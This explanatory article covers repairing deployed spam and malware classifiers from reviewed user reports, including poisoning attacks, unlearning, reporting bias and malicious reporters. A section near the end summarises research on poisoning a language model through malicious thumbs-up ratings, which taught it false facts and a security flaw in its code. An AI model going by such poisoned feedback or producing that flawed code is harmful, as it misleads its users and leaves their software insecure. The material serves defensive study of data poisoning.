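# Repairing deployed classifiers from user-reported errors checked by a trusted reviewer

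## How reports, review and repair fit together

Repair from user reports corrects a machine-learning classifier that is already in service. Users report the inputs it got wrong, a trusted person checks the reports, and the confirmed errors guide a search of the training data for their causes. The administrator then removes the bad data's influence from the model. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018) described the whole procedure in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* and tested their system, KARMA, on spam and malware filters, though most parts of the procedure are older than KARMA.

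A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few categories. A spam filter has two, spam and legitimate mail (called "ham" in the literature). It learns its rules from a training set of past emails, each labeled spam or ham, instead of having them written by hand. The learned rules are called the model. In SpamBayes, an open-source filter, the model is simple enough to read. SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* describe it as a collection of words, each with a spam probability and a ham probability.

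Such a filter can let spam through or block legitimate mail. Blocking legitimate mail is usually worse for the user, because spam in the inbox is a visible nuisance, but a blocked email may go unnoticed. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the typical user rarely opens the folder where blocked email is kept.

An email is misclassified if the deployed filter gives it the wrong verdict, and mislabelled if it is in the training set with the wrong label. Mislabelled emails can cause misclassifications, but a filter can also misclassify email when every label in its training set is correct. A user report is a user's claim that the deployed classifier gave a particular input the wrong label, so it always concerns misclassification. The repair, however, has to be made in the training data, which the user never sees.

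### How training data goes bad

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that a model trained on it makes errors (Cao and colleagues call it pollution). *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to fool a trained model. Evasion leaves nothing in the training set to remove, so this kind of repair does not address it.

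Cao and colleagues consider two ways poisoned data can enter the training set. In one, the administrator hires crowd workers to label the training mail, and some of them deliberately give wrong labels. These workers control the labels but not the emails. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) cites a crowdsourcing case in which mislabelling 3% of the training data was enough to damage detection significantly.

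The other route is through a spam trap, which adds every message it receives to the training set as spam. An attacker who discovers the trap can send it crafted messages, and so controls the content of those samples but not their label. Such traps are still in use. The documentation for the mail server Stalwart lists them among the signals that can turn a message into a training sample.

A crafted message in a spam trap is correctly labelled as spam, but its words harm a classifier trained on it. An attack that alters samples while their labels still look correct to a human is called clean-label poisoning. A reviewer who checked only for wrong labels would miss it.

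The best-known attack on a spam filter works this way. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends spam that contains an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in one version. The filter trains on these messages as spam and raises the spam scores of ordinary words, which makes it more likely to classify later legitimate mail as spam. With a training set of 10,000 emails, 101 attack messages (about 1%) made the SpamBayes filter unusable. The same number of messages built from the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups caused it to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

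Some arithmetic shows why so few messages suffice. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of training spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate training mail that does. Take an invented filter with 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word like "quorum" that occurs in 2 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones. Then s is 0.04%, h is 0.4%, and the score is 0.09, a good sign that the mail is legitimate. Now add 100 dictionary emails. The word occurs in 102 of 5,100 spam emails, s rises to 2%, and the score jumps to 0.83. A hundred messages are few next to 10,000 but a great many next to two. (A commoner word, found in 50 spam and 500 legitimate emails, would only go from 0.09 to 0.23.)

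The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, since it counts messages and not words. Nelson and colleagues note that when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A filter that screened out extremely long emails might have caught this version, although the attacker could presumably adapt.

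### The six steps

The loop that Cao and colleagues propose runs as follows for a spam filter.

1. The administrator trains the filter on labelled mail, some of which may be poisoned.
2. Users receive their mail through the filter and report messages that it misclassified.
3. A trusted reviewer, who may be the administrator, checks the reports and discards the false ones. The confirmed errors, ideally with a few correctly classified emails added, form the oracle dataset ("oracle" is the literature's name for the reviewer).
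4. KARMA searches the training set for the cause set, the samples whose removal makes the verified errors disappear.
5. The reviewer inspects the cause set and decides which of its samples are really poisoned.
6. The system unlearns those samples: it updates the model so that it behaves as if they had never been in the training data.

If users go on reporting errors after the repair, the administrator builds a new oracle dataset and runs the loop again.

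The reviewer has two tasks in this scheme. In step 3, the reviewer reads mail that arrived during use and decides whether the filter misclassified it. In step 5, the reviewer reads training samples and decides whether somebody tampered with them. The second task is probably harder. A dictionary email is spam and is labelled "spam", so checking the label does not reveal the attack, and the reviewer has to recognise it from the message. The cause set can also contain innocent samples. If the training mail lacks examples of some category, the search may return correctly labelled samples that merely fail to represent that category. Fixing this requires adding data, which KARMA does not do.

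The reviewer has much less to read when checking reported errors than when inspecting the whole training set. Real training sets can hold millions of samples, and Cao and colleagues call it hopeless for an administrator to inspect them all by hand. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about the datasets used in deep learning.

Cao and colleagues assume that the administrator, who reviews the reports, is "absolutely trustworthy". Because the loop treats the administrator's verdicts as true, this assumption has to cover competence as well as honesty. They take most users to be honest but allow that some are malicious. Step 3 is meant to stop false reports, and the administrator may block users who send them. They set no limit on how much of the training data an attacker can poison, but they expect attackers in practice to use as little poison as will work, because a small amount is less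 likely to be noticed.

### Unlearning by subtraction

One way to carry out step 6 is to delete the poisoned samples and retrain from scratch, but this is slow on a large training set, and the filter stays vulnerable in the meantime. Cao and Yang found a faster method that works for many learning algorithms. They rewrite the algorithm so that the model depends on the training data only through a small number of sums, which they store alongside the model. To remove a sample, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model.

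The model is Learn(G₁, …, Gₘ), where each G is the sum, over all training samples, of some quantity g computed from a sample and its label. Forgetting sample p means replacing each G with G − g(p). If the algorithm chooses in advance which sums to use, the new sums and the resulting model are identical to those from retraining without p.

Naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, fits this form well because its sums are plain counts. To unlearn one spam email, the system subtracts one from the total number of emails, the number of spam emails, and the spam count of every word in the email. In the invented filter, unlearning a single dictionary email changes the figures for "quorum" from 102 in 5,100 to 101 in 5,099, and the score barely changes. Unlearning all hundred restores the original figures of 2 in 5,000 and the original score of 0.09.

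Partial removal works much less well. The score is still 0.72 after removing half of the dictionary emails, and 0.52 after removing 80% of them. Other kinds of model have a similar problem, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), which reports that existing methods for undoing the effects of bad data degrade rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of it, and that even full retraining is not a gold standard because the unidentified samples stay in the training set.

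Spam filters could subtract a training email from their models long before 2015. Peters (2003), answering a SpamBayes user who wanted to take back a training mistake, wrote that the maths was "exactly reversible" and that the classifier already had an unlearn function. A few months earlier, Hammond (2002) had fixed a bug in that function, which added one to the count of legitimate emails instead of subtracting one (*spambayes classifier.py,1.61,1.62*). The manual for *sa-learn*, the training tool of another popular filter, SpamAssassin, lists a "forget" option. Cao and Yang generalised subtraction to any algorithm that fits the summation form, and their method also updates the choice of which features the model uses. For algorithms that learn in repeated passes, it subtracts the sample and then resumes training from the old solution, which is usually close to the new one.

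Cao and Yang found that retraining Zozzle, a JavaScript malware detector, took over a day, while unlearning a sample took less than a second. They recommend unlearning for small removals, and retraining may work better when the data to forget is a large part of the training set.

### Measuring the search and the repair

In step 4, the search has to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the search flags. The true negative rate is the share of clean samples that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

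Cao and colleagues report KARMA's true positive and true negative rates but give no figure for its precision, which they describe as high. Precision determines how many clean samples the reviewer has to read in step 5, and it can be low even when the other two rates are high. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training emails are poisoned, and that a search has a true positive rate of 98% and a true negative rate of 95%. It flags 98 poisoned emails and 495 clean ones, so only about one flagged email in six is poisoned.

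The same terms are used for the spam filter, which can cause confusion. A filter's precision is the share of the messages it marks as spam that are spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) uses the word in this sense when it describes a 2004 forerunner of the dictionary attack. In the 2004 attack, adding common English words to spam cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

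The usual measure of whether a repair worked is the filter's accuracy, the share of emails it classifies correctly, on a held-out test set of labelled emails that were not used in training or repair. Accuracy on the oracle dataset is unsuitable because KARMA uses it to steer its search. The oracle dataset also consists mostly of known errors, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary mail.

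### Why not stop the poison earlier

Other defences act before the filter goes into service. An administrator can screen suspicious samples out of the training set, or use a robust training method, designed to limit the damage from bad samples. Cao and colleagues suggest combining both with KARMA, which would handle the poisoned samples that get past them.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defenses against attack emails that poison the training data of the SpamBayes spam filter. The first is a screen that trains a small filter with and without a candidate email, compares the errors, and rejects the email if adding it raises them too much. In a preliminary test, the screen caught every dictionary attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The second defense reset the filter's decision thresholds to suit the poisoned data. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail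 as spam, but it put almost all spam in its third category, "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

The screen failed completely against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of words the email is likely to contain. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target emails. A screen that measures harm to existing mail detects little of this because the target email has not arrived yet.

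User reports can supply a specific error to trace, which the screen lacks. If a user reports that the filter blocked the bid, the administrator can try to trace the mistake to particular training samples, and perhaps to the hired labeller or the trap that let them in, and then close off the source. But somebody has to notice the error first, which is harder when the bid is in the spam folder.

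## What a user report records, and which errors go unreported

When a user presses a "report spam" button, the mail system stores a record. To be useful for a repair, the record must contain the message, the label the filter gave it, the label the user claims is correct, the user's identity and the time. The message should be a full copy, including headers, because the search for causes involves comparing it with the training samples. The filter's label must be the one it gave at delivery, because the administrator may have retrained the filter since then and the new version may label the message differently. The identity lets the administrator look up how often that user's earlier reports were correct.

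The label a user claims is correct adds information only when a filter has three or more labels, because with two, anyone who disputes "spam" is claiming "legitimate". In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) gave the employees of a large company a button for reporting suspicious email. On average, 68% of the reports were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. The difference consists of reports of spam, which was bad email but not the kind the button was for.

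A user who reports an error is claiming that the filter made a mistake. A vote is only a user's answer when asked whether a message is spam, and the voter may not know what the filter decided. A preference rating records what a user wants, so two users can rate the same newsletter in opposite ways and both be right. A user who appeals asks the operator to reverse one decision, for instance to release a blocked message, and the operator can do so without changing the model.

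In practice one button often collects several of these. *The War Against Spam*, an account of email filtering at Google by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, gives the company's definition of spam as anything the user does not want, so a click on "Report Spam" may only mean that somebody is tired of a newsletter. Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent dating back to a 2003 application, mentions users who forget that they subscribed to a mailing list and label it junk.

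Gray mail is email that one user could reasonably call spam and another legitimate. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) note in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* that users often disagree about it. In *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack (2008) estimates that users disagree significantly about perhaps 3% of messages. According to *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008), even an optimal filter will do badly on gray mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account. A user's report can therefore be honest even when there is nothing in the training data to fix.

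### A biased sample of errors

Suppose in one week 200 spam messages reach inboxes and 200 legitimate messages land in junk folders. Users see every message in the inbox but only 10% of those in junk, and they report 20% of the errors they see. The administrator receives 40 reports of missed spam and 4 of blocked mail, although the two errors are equally common. An administrator who judged the filter by these counts alone would think it too lenient and might make it stricter, which would block more legitimate mail.

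The 10% in the example is invented, and evidence on the real figure is limited. Taylor and colleagues write that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder. But Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of over 1,000 website visitors in which 52% of respondents said they regularly checked theirs and only 12% said they never did. Visitors to a site about spam and malware are probably more careful than most, and people who check the folder regularly may only skim it. If users saw half of their junk mail, the example would give 20 reports of blocked mail instead of 4.

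An administrator who knew the rates at which users see and report errors could estimate the number of errors from the number of reports. The expected number of reports is the number of errors, times the chance that a user sees the error, times the chance that a user who sees it recognises and reports it. If those chances are 0.1 and 0.2, then 4 reports suggest 4 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 200 errors. But the rates are rarely known, and small counts vary widely by chance. When the expected number is 4, anything from 1 to 8 reports would be unremarkable, giving estimates from 50 to 400 errors.

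In the extreme case, users never open the junk folder. Machine learning researchers call this one-sided feedback, meaning that labels arrive only for items the model put in one of its categories. Sculley (2007) found, in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, that it can severely impair classifiers that learn from their mistakes, such as the Perceptron, a simple model that changes its weights only after an error. If users report only missed spam, every correction pushes the model towards blocking more mail.

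A user who sees an error must also recognise it as one. Lain and colleagues sent employees simulated phishing emails designed to make them, for example, enter a password or enable macros in an attachment. Of the employees who complied and got no explanation afterwards, 6% reported the email immediately. The people whom an error harms most directly may therefore be the least likely to report it. Malware victims are probably even less likely to report an error, because a malicious program that gets past the detector can appear to work normally. Cao and colleagues allow for reports from independent testers as well as users, and give the file-scanning service VirusTotal as an example.

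Some people benefit from the errors they see. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers regularly test whether their messages get through. A spammer whose test succeeds has found a misclassification that he will not report. Cormack points out that some recipients want mail that society at large considers unwanted, such as offers of illegal goods.

Reporting habits also vary between groups. In the phishing study, employees who used computers frequently reported 22% of the simulated emails they received. Those who used only specialised software for repetitive tasks reported 7.6%, and were also the most vulnerable to phishing. Phishing emails that a classifier misses are therefore most likely to do harm in the group least likely to report them.

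Missing reports matter less when many people encounter the same error. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 employees of a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely come within five minutes. One report can also help find many unreported copies. In the last five months of the study, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails, and a search for similar messages found 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

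If the attacker writes to a single employee, no other recipient can report the message, and there may be no similar messages to find. The chance of a report is that one person's reporting rate, roughly 8% to 22%. Poisoning can also produce errors this rare, as the focused attack of Nelson and colleagues does. At the invented rates above, a single blocked email has a 2% chance of being reported. Another example is a backdoor, a poisoning effect that causes errors only on inputs containing the attacker's trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attacker decides how many of those inputs anyone receives.

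So the lack of a report is weak evidence that the filter was right. It is nevertheless tempting to use it as a label, because users mark only errors and a filter needs correctly classified examples to train on as well. Taylor and colleagues describe what can happen when a new kind of spam appears and fewer than half of its recipients report it. If the operator treats unreported mail as legitimate, most copies enter the training set with the wrong label. The feedback system has then mislabelled the data without any help from an attacker. (Google uses heuristics to choose which unreported messages to train on, but Taylor and colleagues do not describe them.)

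### How accurate and how fast honest reporters are

The study by Lain and colleagues is unusually good evidence because it followed people at their ordinary work for 15 months, from July 2019 to October 2020. The company had more than 56,000 employees, of whom 14,773 received simulated phishing emails at random times and about 21,000 had the reporting button. The researchers judged whether reports were correct using the verdicts of an anti-phishing appliance, as corrected by the company's IT department.

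The 68% figure probably overstates the reporters' accuracy, because it seems to include reports of the simulated emails, which were all phishing by construction. Employees also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 1,289 (18%) were something worse. Even if spam counts as a correct report, only about half of the reports of real mail were right. The figure for real mail is more relevant to a reviewer, who will not have planted any of the errors.

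Reporters varied widely in accuracy. Over 60% were right at least 80% of the time, while 22% were always wrong, though most of these had reported only one email. The most active tenth of reporters were only about 5% more accurate than average.

About 10% of reports on simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Taylor and colleagues write that the source and content of a phishing campaign can change hourly, so many reports would arrive in time to be useful. Reporting did not slow down over the 15 months. Employees who received confirmation of correct reports made more correct reports than employees who heard back only about false alarms, but this comparison is somewhat confounded because an employee had to make a correct report to receive the confirmation.

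People who judge email fairly well can still produce many false reports. The best evidence on their judgement comes from votes on SpamOrHam, a website that showed visitors random messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails and asked them to choose spam, ham or not sure (Virus Bulletin, 2006). Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, took two independent votes on each of 80,476 of these messages and found that the two votes disagreed on 10% of them. If each voter errs at random with probability e, two voters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 10% disagreement means each was wrong about 5% of the time.

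Cormack and Kołcz also examined a collection in which volunteers had labelled messages from their own mailboxes. Those labels seemed to contain about as much random error as the labels from these voters, who were reading strangers' mail, so unfamiliarity with the mail may not explain the voters' mistakes.

A 5% error rate is higher than that of the best filters. Cormack and Kołcz cite one with an error rate below 0.5% when trained and tested on accurate labels. If a filter gets 50 of 10,000 messages wrong and a person independently gets 500 wrong, they disagree on about 545 messages, and the person is right about 48 of those, or 9%. A user can therefore be right about 95% of all mail and still be wrong in most disagreements with the filter. Real users do better than this when they report, presumably because they report only cases that seem clear to them.

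Researchers disagree about how much harm such mistakes do when a filter trains on them directly. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that noisy feedback can harm or even break filters, and that real people's mistakes did more damage than artificial random ones. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) questioned the second finding and thought the damage much smaller. They argued that errors in the test labels had distorted the earlier results.

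One filter, trained on the volunteers' votes, had an error rate of 6.8% when they tested it against other volunteers' votes. The rate was 1.8% against the more careful labels of the Text Retrieval Conference, which had published the emails, and 0.85% against labels that combined the verdicts of all the tested filters. The last figure may be too low, because the filters could share some mistakes. But if it is roughly right, most of the 6.8% came from mistakes in the votes used to test the filter. In the repair loop, a reviewer checks the reports before they affect the model, so honest mistakes mainly take up the reviewer's time.

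### Asking random users about random messages

Microsoft's patent proposes polling users about their mail instead of waiting for complaints. Before the filter acts on incoming mail, the system randomly selects some of the messages addressed to participating users, whom the patent calls "spam fighters". It puts a copy of each selected message in the recipient's inbox, marked as a poll, and asks the recipient to vote on whether the message is legitimate or junk. The votes go into a database that the operator uses to train the next filter.

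A legitimate email that the filter blocks is as likely to be selected as a spam message it misses, whether or not the user opens the junk folder or suspects an error. The operator can also estimate the share of mail the filter misclassifies, which can't be calculated from a count of complaints. Facebook (2019) makes a similar distinction for fake accounts. If a crude attacker creates a hundred million accounts and Facebook removes them immediately, the number of removals rises sharply even though no user encountered any of the accounts. Facebook considers prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake, a better measure.

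Polling puts spam that the filter had caught into participants' inboxes. Participants also receive some messages twice, since the poll is a copy. The operator has to limit the number of polls per user, because a spammer could otherwise open an account, send it millions of spam messages and vote them all legitimate. To check that voters are reliable, the patent suggests mixing in test messages with known answers, which take up more of the voters' time. The sample also leaves out some mail, because some servers refuse everything from blacklisted addresses and the system cannot poll users about messages it never received.

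The larger difficulty with polling is that errors are rare. Suppose the junk folders in the example hold 50,000 messages, 200 of them legitimate. A poll on 1,000 random junk messages would contain about 4 legitimate ones, no more than users reported without being asked. If voters err 5% of the time, they would also call about 50 spam messages legitimate, and a reviewer would have to read about 54 messages to find the 4 legitimate ones. Polling on this scale is possible, since the volunteers who labelled their own mail for the collection that Cormack and Kołcz studied answered questions about 198,574 randomly selected messages. But polling is much better for measuring how biased the reports are than for replacing them.

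Sculley's work suggests a way to choose the messages that needs fewer labels. Apple tasting, an older approach to one-sided feedback, occasionally accepts an item that the model would have rejected, to get its label. Sculley found that this may request more labels than necessary, and reduced the number with active learning, which requests labels only where they are likely to be informative. The reduction may not carry over to poisoned filters, because active learning often selects borderline cases, and poisoning can push a legitimate message's score far past the decision threshold.

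### Poison that nobody reports

KARMA may miss some poisoned samples. Cao and colleagues suggest that if the remaining ones cause no misclassifications that users notice, "their harm may be little". This is reasonable for attacks that work in bulk. If leftover poison from a dictionary attack keeps blocking ordinary mail, users will continue to report errors and the administrator can run the loop again. Otherwise, the poison is too weak to change any verdicts.

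The argument is much weaker for the blocked bid from the focused attack. Suppose one group of leftover samples lets 200 spam messages into inboxes, and each wastes five seconds of its reader's time. Readers lose about 17 minutes in total, and at the rates above the administrator receives 40 reports. Another group blocks only the bid, so the company never considers the offer, and the expected number of reports is 0.02. Here the number of reports is a very poor measure of the harm. A backdoor is even harder to judge from reports, because it causes no errors until the attacker uses the trigger.

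Administrators can estimate roughly how much they can infer from a lack of reports. If each wrongly blocked message has an independent 2% chance of being reported, the filter must wrongly block about 150 messages before the administrator has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. For missed spam, with a 20% chance each, 14 messages are enough. An administrator who has received no reports for a month can therefore be fairly confident that the filter is not letting through much spam, but can conclude much less about wrongly blocked mail and almost nothing about a single targeted message.

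Random polling does not help much here either. If the system polls users on 1% of their mail, it has a 1% chance of selecting the bid. Cormack notes that the damage from a lost email depends partly on whether the recipient learns through some other medium that it is missing. With a bid, the best hope may be that the bidder telephones to ask why nobody replied. But the bidder does not use the filter and has no button for reporting errors, so the administrator will learn of the error only if outsiders have a way to complain.

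## Malicious reporters

Some people use the reporting button dishonestly. A spammer who controls several thousand webmail accounts can vote several thousand times, and the votes look to the filter's operator like the opinions of several thousand users.

Malicious reporting takes four forms. A reporter can deny a real error. For example, when spam reaches inboxes and honest users complain, the spammer's accounts vote that the message is legitimate. A reporter can invent an error, for instance by claiming that the filter was wrong to block a spam message or to deliver a competitor's newsletter. A reporter can flood the reviewer with so many reports that the genuine ones go unread. Finally, a reporter can send only true reports, chosen so that the repair helps one kind of mail at the expense of another.

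A reviewer who read every report and never made a mistake would defeat denial and invention, but flooding makes it impossible to read every report. Selective true reporting is harder to deal with, because every report would pass review.

### Votes from spammers' accounts

A false vote can affect more than the message it concerns. In the Gmail system that Taylor and colleagues describe, clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" feed a reputation score for the sender's domain and internet address, and the filter immediately labels mail from very low-scoring senders as spam. A spammer who collects enough "Not Spam" clicks can improve the chances of his later mail. Accounts are not hard to get. Spammers used programs to open thousands of them for sending spam, and had people solve the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs.

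Spammers also take over accounts that belong to other people. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found hijacked accounts voting "not spam" on incoming spam. Such votes cause the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the addresses that send it can continue for longer. Existing detection methods could not find these accounts, so the researchers developed one based on clustering, which groups accounts that resemble each other. (A single account that votes "not spam" now and then presumably looks normal, since honest users do this too.)

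The method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues rate it nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for accounts that send spam. If the false positive rate is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would still flag 170,000 of them.

*Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (Virus Bulletin, 2010) reports that Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several companies he controlled for sending unwanted mail to users of Hotmail, its webmail service, and for gaming the spam filter. An associate of the man answered that the messages were not spam, because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Microsoft alleged that the defendant had created those users' accounts for this purpose. If so, the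 false votes served both to mislead the filter and to support the claim that people wanted the mail. These are allegations, not court findings, although Microsoft had sued the same man over spam in 2003 and he had settled for $2 million.

Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, describes similar attacks on Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning*. He writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and he counts at least four large attempts to mislead the classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether any of them succeeded.

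False reports can also target legitimate content. Bursztein mentions a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, and a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He advises designers to assume that somebody will use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users. With a spam filter, for example, an attacker could use many accounts to report a competitor's newsletter as spam.

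### Ratings that nobody reviews

Some systems learn from user feedback that no reviewer has checked. Providers of language models, for example, periodically retrain them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what one malicious user could do to such a model. The attacker can choose what to ask and how to rate the answers, but cannot write them. He gets the model to sometimes produce a false statement and gives it a thumbs-up when it appears.

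The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model describe an imaginary animal, the "wag", as real. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In a test with false financial news, the rate of false answers rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so an operator who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

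Honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. In the financial news test, 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If so, having many honest users doesn't make a provider much safer.

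The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the wag and the financial news, it returned to its original answers for most of the dataset sizes the researchers tried. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Computer code was an exception. After an attack that favoured a particular security flaw, 60% of the model's answers contained that flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to teach it a new fact. They tested small open models and could not evaluate the safeguards in commercial ones.

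A reviewer would have stopped most of these attacks. Anybody who looked up the wag would have rejected a rating that praised the false answer. The insecure code is harder to catch because it does what the user asked, and a reviewer without security training might well have approved it.

### Flooding and reporter reputation

A reviewer can stop false reports only by reading them. In the earlier invented example, the administrator received 44 genuine reports in a week, 4 of them about blocked mail. Suppose an attacker adds 956 false reports and the reviewer has time to read 200 of the 1,000, picked at random. The reviewer will read about 9 of the genuine reports, probably including no more than one about blocked mail. A larger share of the reports the reviewer confirms will also be false, because there are more false reports to misjudge.

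Grouping similar reports would let a reviewer judge each group once, and an attacker would have to report many different messages to take up much of the reviewer's time. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, worked with about 1.5 million spam reports a day from a large email provider. When they counted near-identical messages as one, about 6,800 remained, or one for every 220 reports.

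The administrator can also give priority to people with a high reporter reputation, a score that weights a user's new reports by how often their past ones proved right. Zheleva and colleagues built a filter around a similar score, which measures agreement with other trusted users rather than with a reviewer. Each user has a trust score t between 0 and 1, and new users start at 0. If several trusted users report a message as spam and their scores add up to more than a threshold, the filter treats similar messages as spam.

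It then updates the scores. Some of the first users to report the message gain trust:

t becomes t + α(1 − t)

Users who claim that the message is not spam lose trust:

t becomes t − βt

Here α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how quickly users gain and lose trust. A user can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but loses it for every false "not spam" report.

With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and a trust threshold of 0.9, a new account that earned a reward every day would become trusted after 22 days. One false "not spam" report would then cut its score from 0.90 to 0.09, and it would need another 21 days to recover. But on the real data, Zheleva and colleagues used α = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.3, at which an account could become trusted within a day or two.

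A spammer has an advantage in collecting rewards, because he knows when his own spam will arrive and can be the first to report it. Zheleva and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters. (In their tests on real data, they used the simpler rule and rewarded the first.)

The tests showed that a fairly small group of trusted users can be useful. The 34,803 trusted users, less than 1% of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for other users. But the 43.8% applies only if the system acts on a single trusted report, and it fell significantly when the system required more. Most of the coverage came from the users initially chosen for their good records, who reported 40.8% of the campaigns before the system had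 added anyone. The researchers could not measure how often trusted users reported legitimate mail, because nobody had labelled the legitimate messages.

That test had no malicious users, so Zheleva and colleagues also ran a simulation in which malicious users made up 15% of the accounts and half of each day's reporters. These users reported spam correctly 30% of the time to earn trust. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the trusted group ended up with no malicious users but contained only 78% of the honest ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it contained all of the honest users, but 14% of the group was malicious. An operator who wants to keep attackers out should therefore expect to exclude some honest users too.

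### Accounts that earn trust and then spend it

An attacker can report honestly until their accounts are trusted. In the simulation, the malicious share of the trusted group rose as malicious users told the truth more often. It stayed below 20% when malicious users held 15% of all accounts, which Zheleva and colleagues consider a reasonable limit. But if attackers can make up roughly the same share of the trusted group as of the whole population, reputation no longer separates them from honest users.

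An attacker does not need many accounts. By default, the spam threshold was 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, about 70 fully trusted accounts, or about 230 that had just passed the trust threshold of 0.3, could get a message classified as spam. Ramachandran and colleagues flagged 1.1 million accounts at the provider they studied. Zheleva and colleagues think the danger to personal mail is small, because the attacker's accounts would need to receive the same message or a very similar one. Newsletters and mailing lists are easier targets.

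This system uses "not spam" reports only to reduce trust, so trusted accounts cannot directly get spam delivered. They can still hide real errors by not reporting them. If a large part of the trusted group stops reporting, the remaining members may be too few to reach the threshold, and the system then stops catching spam. The provider loses only the extra protection, because its ordinary filter keeps working.

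Reputation systems also rely on a user's past accuracy predicting their future accuracy, which may not hold even for honest people. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) cites research on LinkedIn which found that only a small number of users were consistently good at recognising fake accounts over time.

### Testing a random share of the reports

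A score based on agreement with other users helps little when only one person has reported an item. *Monitoring Algorithms for Negative Feedback Systems* (Sandler and Muthukrishnan, 2010) presents a method developed for this situation at Google, where users flag things like abusive comments and few items get more than one flag. The method uses only the user's own record to decide whether to accept a flag, reject it, or have a person check it.

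The simplest version either accepts or tests. It tests each flag with a probability p, which starts at 1 and falls as the user's flags prove true. When a test reveals a false flag, the system has probably accepted other false flags from the same user without testing them, on average (1 − p)/p of them. If it tests one flag in ten, for instance, it misses about nine false flags for each one it catches. It adds this estimate to a running total, L. After i flags, the probability of testing the next one is

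p = 1 / (εi + 1 − L)

where ε is the share of wrong decisions that the operator is willing to accept.

Suppose ε is 10% and a user sends 90 true flags. The system then tests the next one with probability 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. If the user now starts to lie, he will get about ten false flags accepted before a test catches one. L then jumps to about 10, which cancels the credit from his 90 true flags and returns the probability of a test to about 90%.

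Sandler and Muthukrishnan proved that the expected number of wrong decisions is at most ε times the number of flags, whatever the user does, even if he sees how the system treats each flag and adapts. The full method also runs a second version that either tests or rejects each flag, and follows whichever version is less likely to test. If a user nearly always lies, the system soon rejects most of his flags unread.

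The method was tested on about 230,000 real flags that some 650 users of Google services had submitted over about two years. With ε at 10%, a person would have had to test only about one flag in three.

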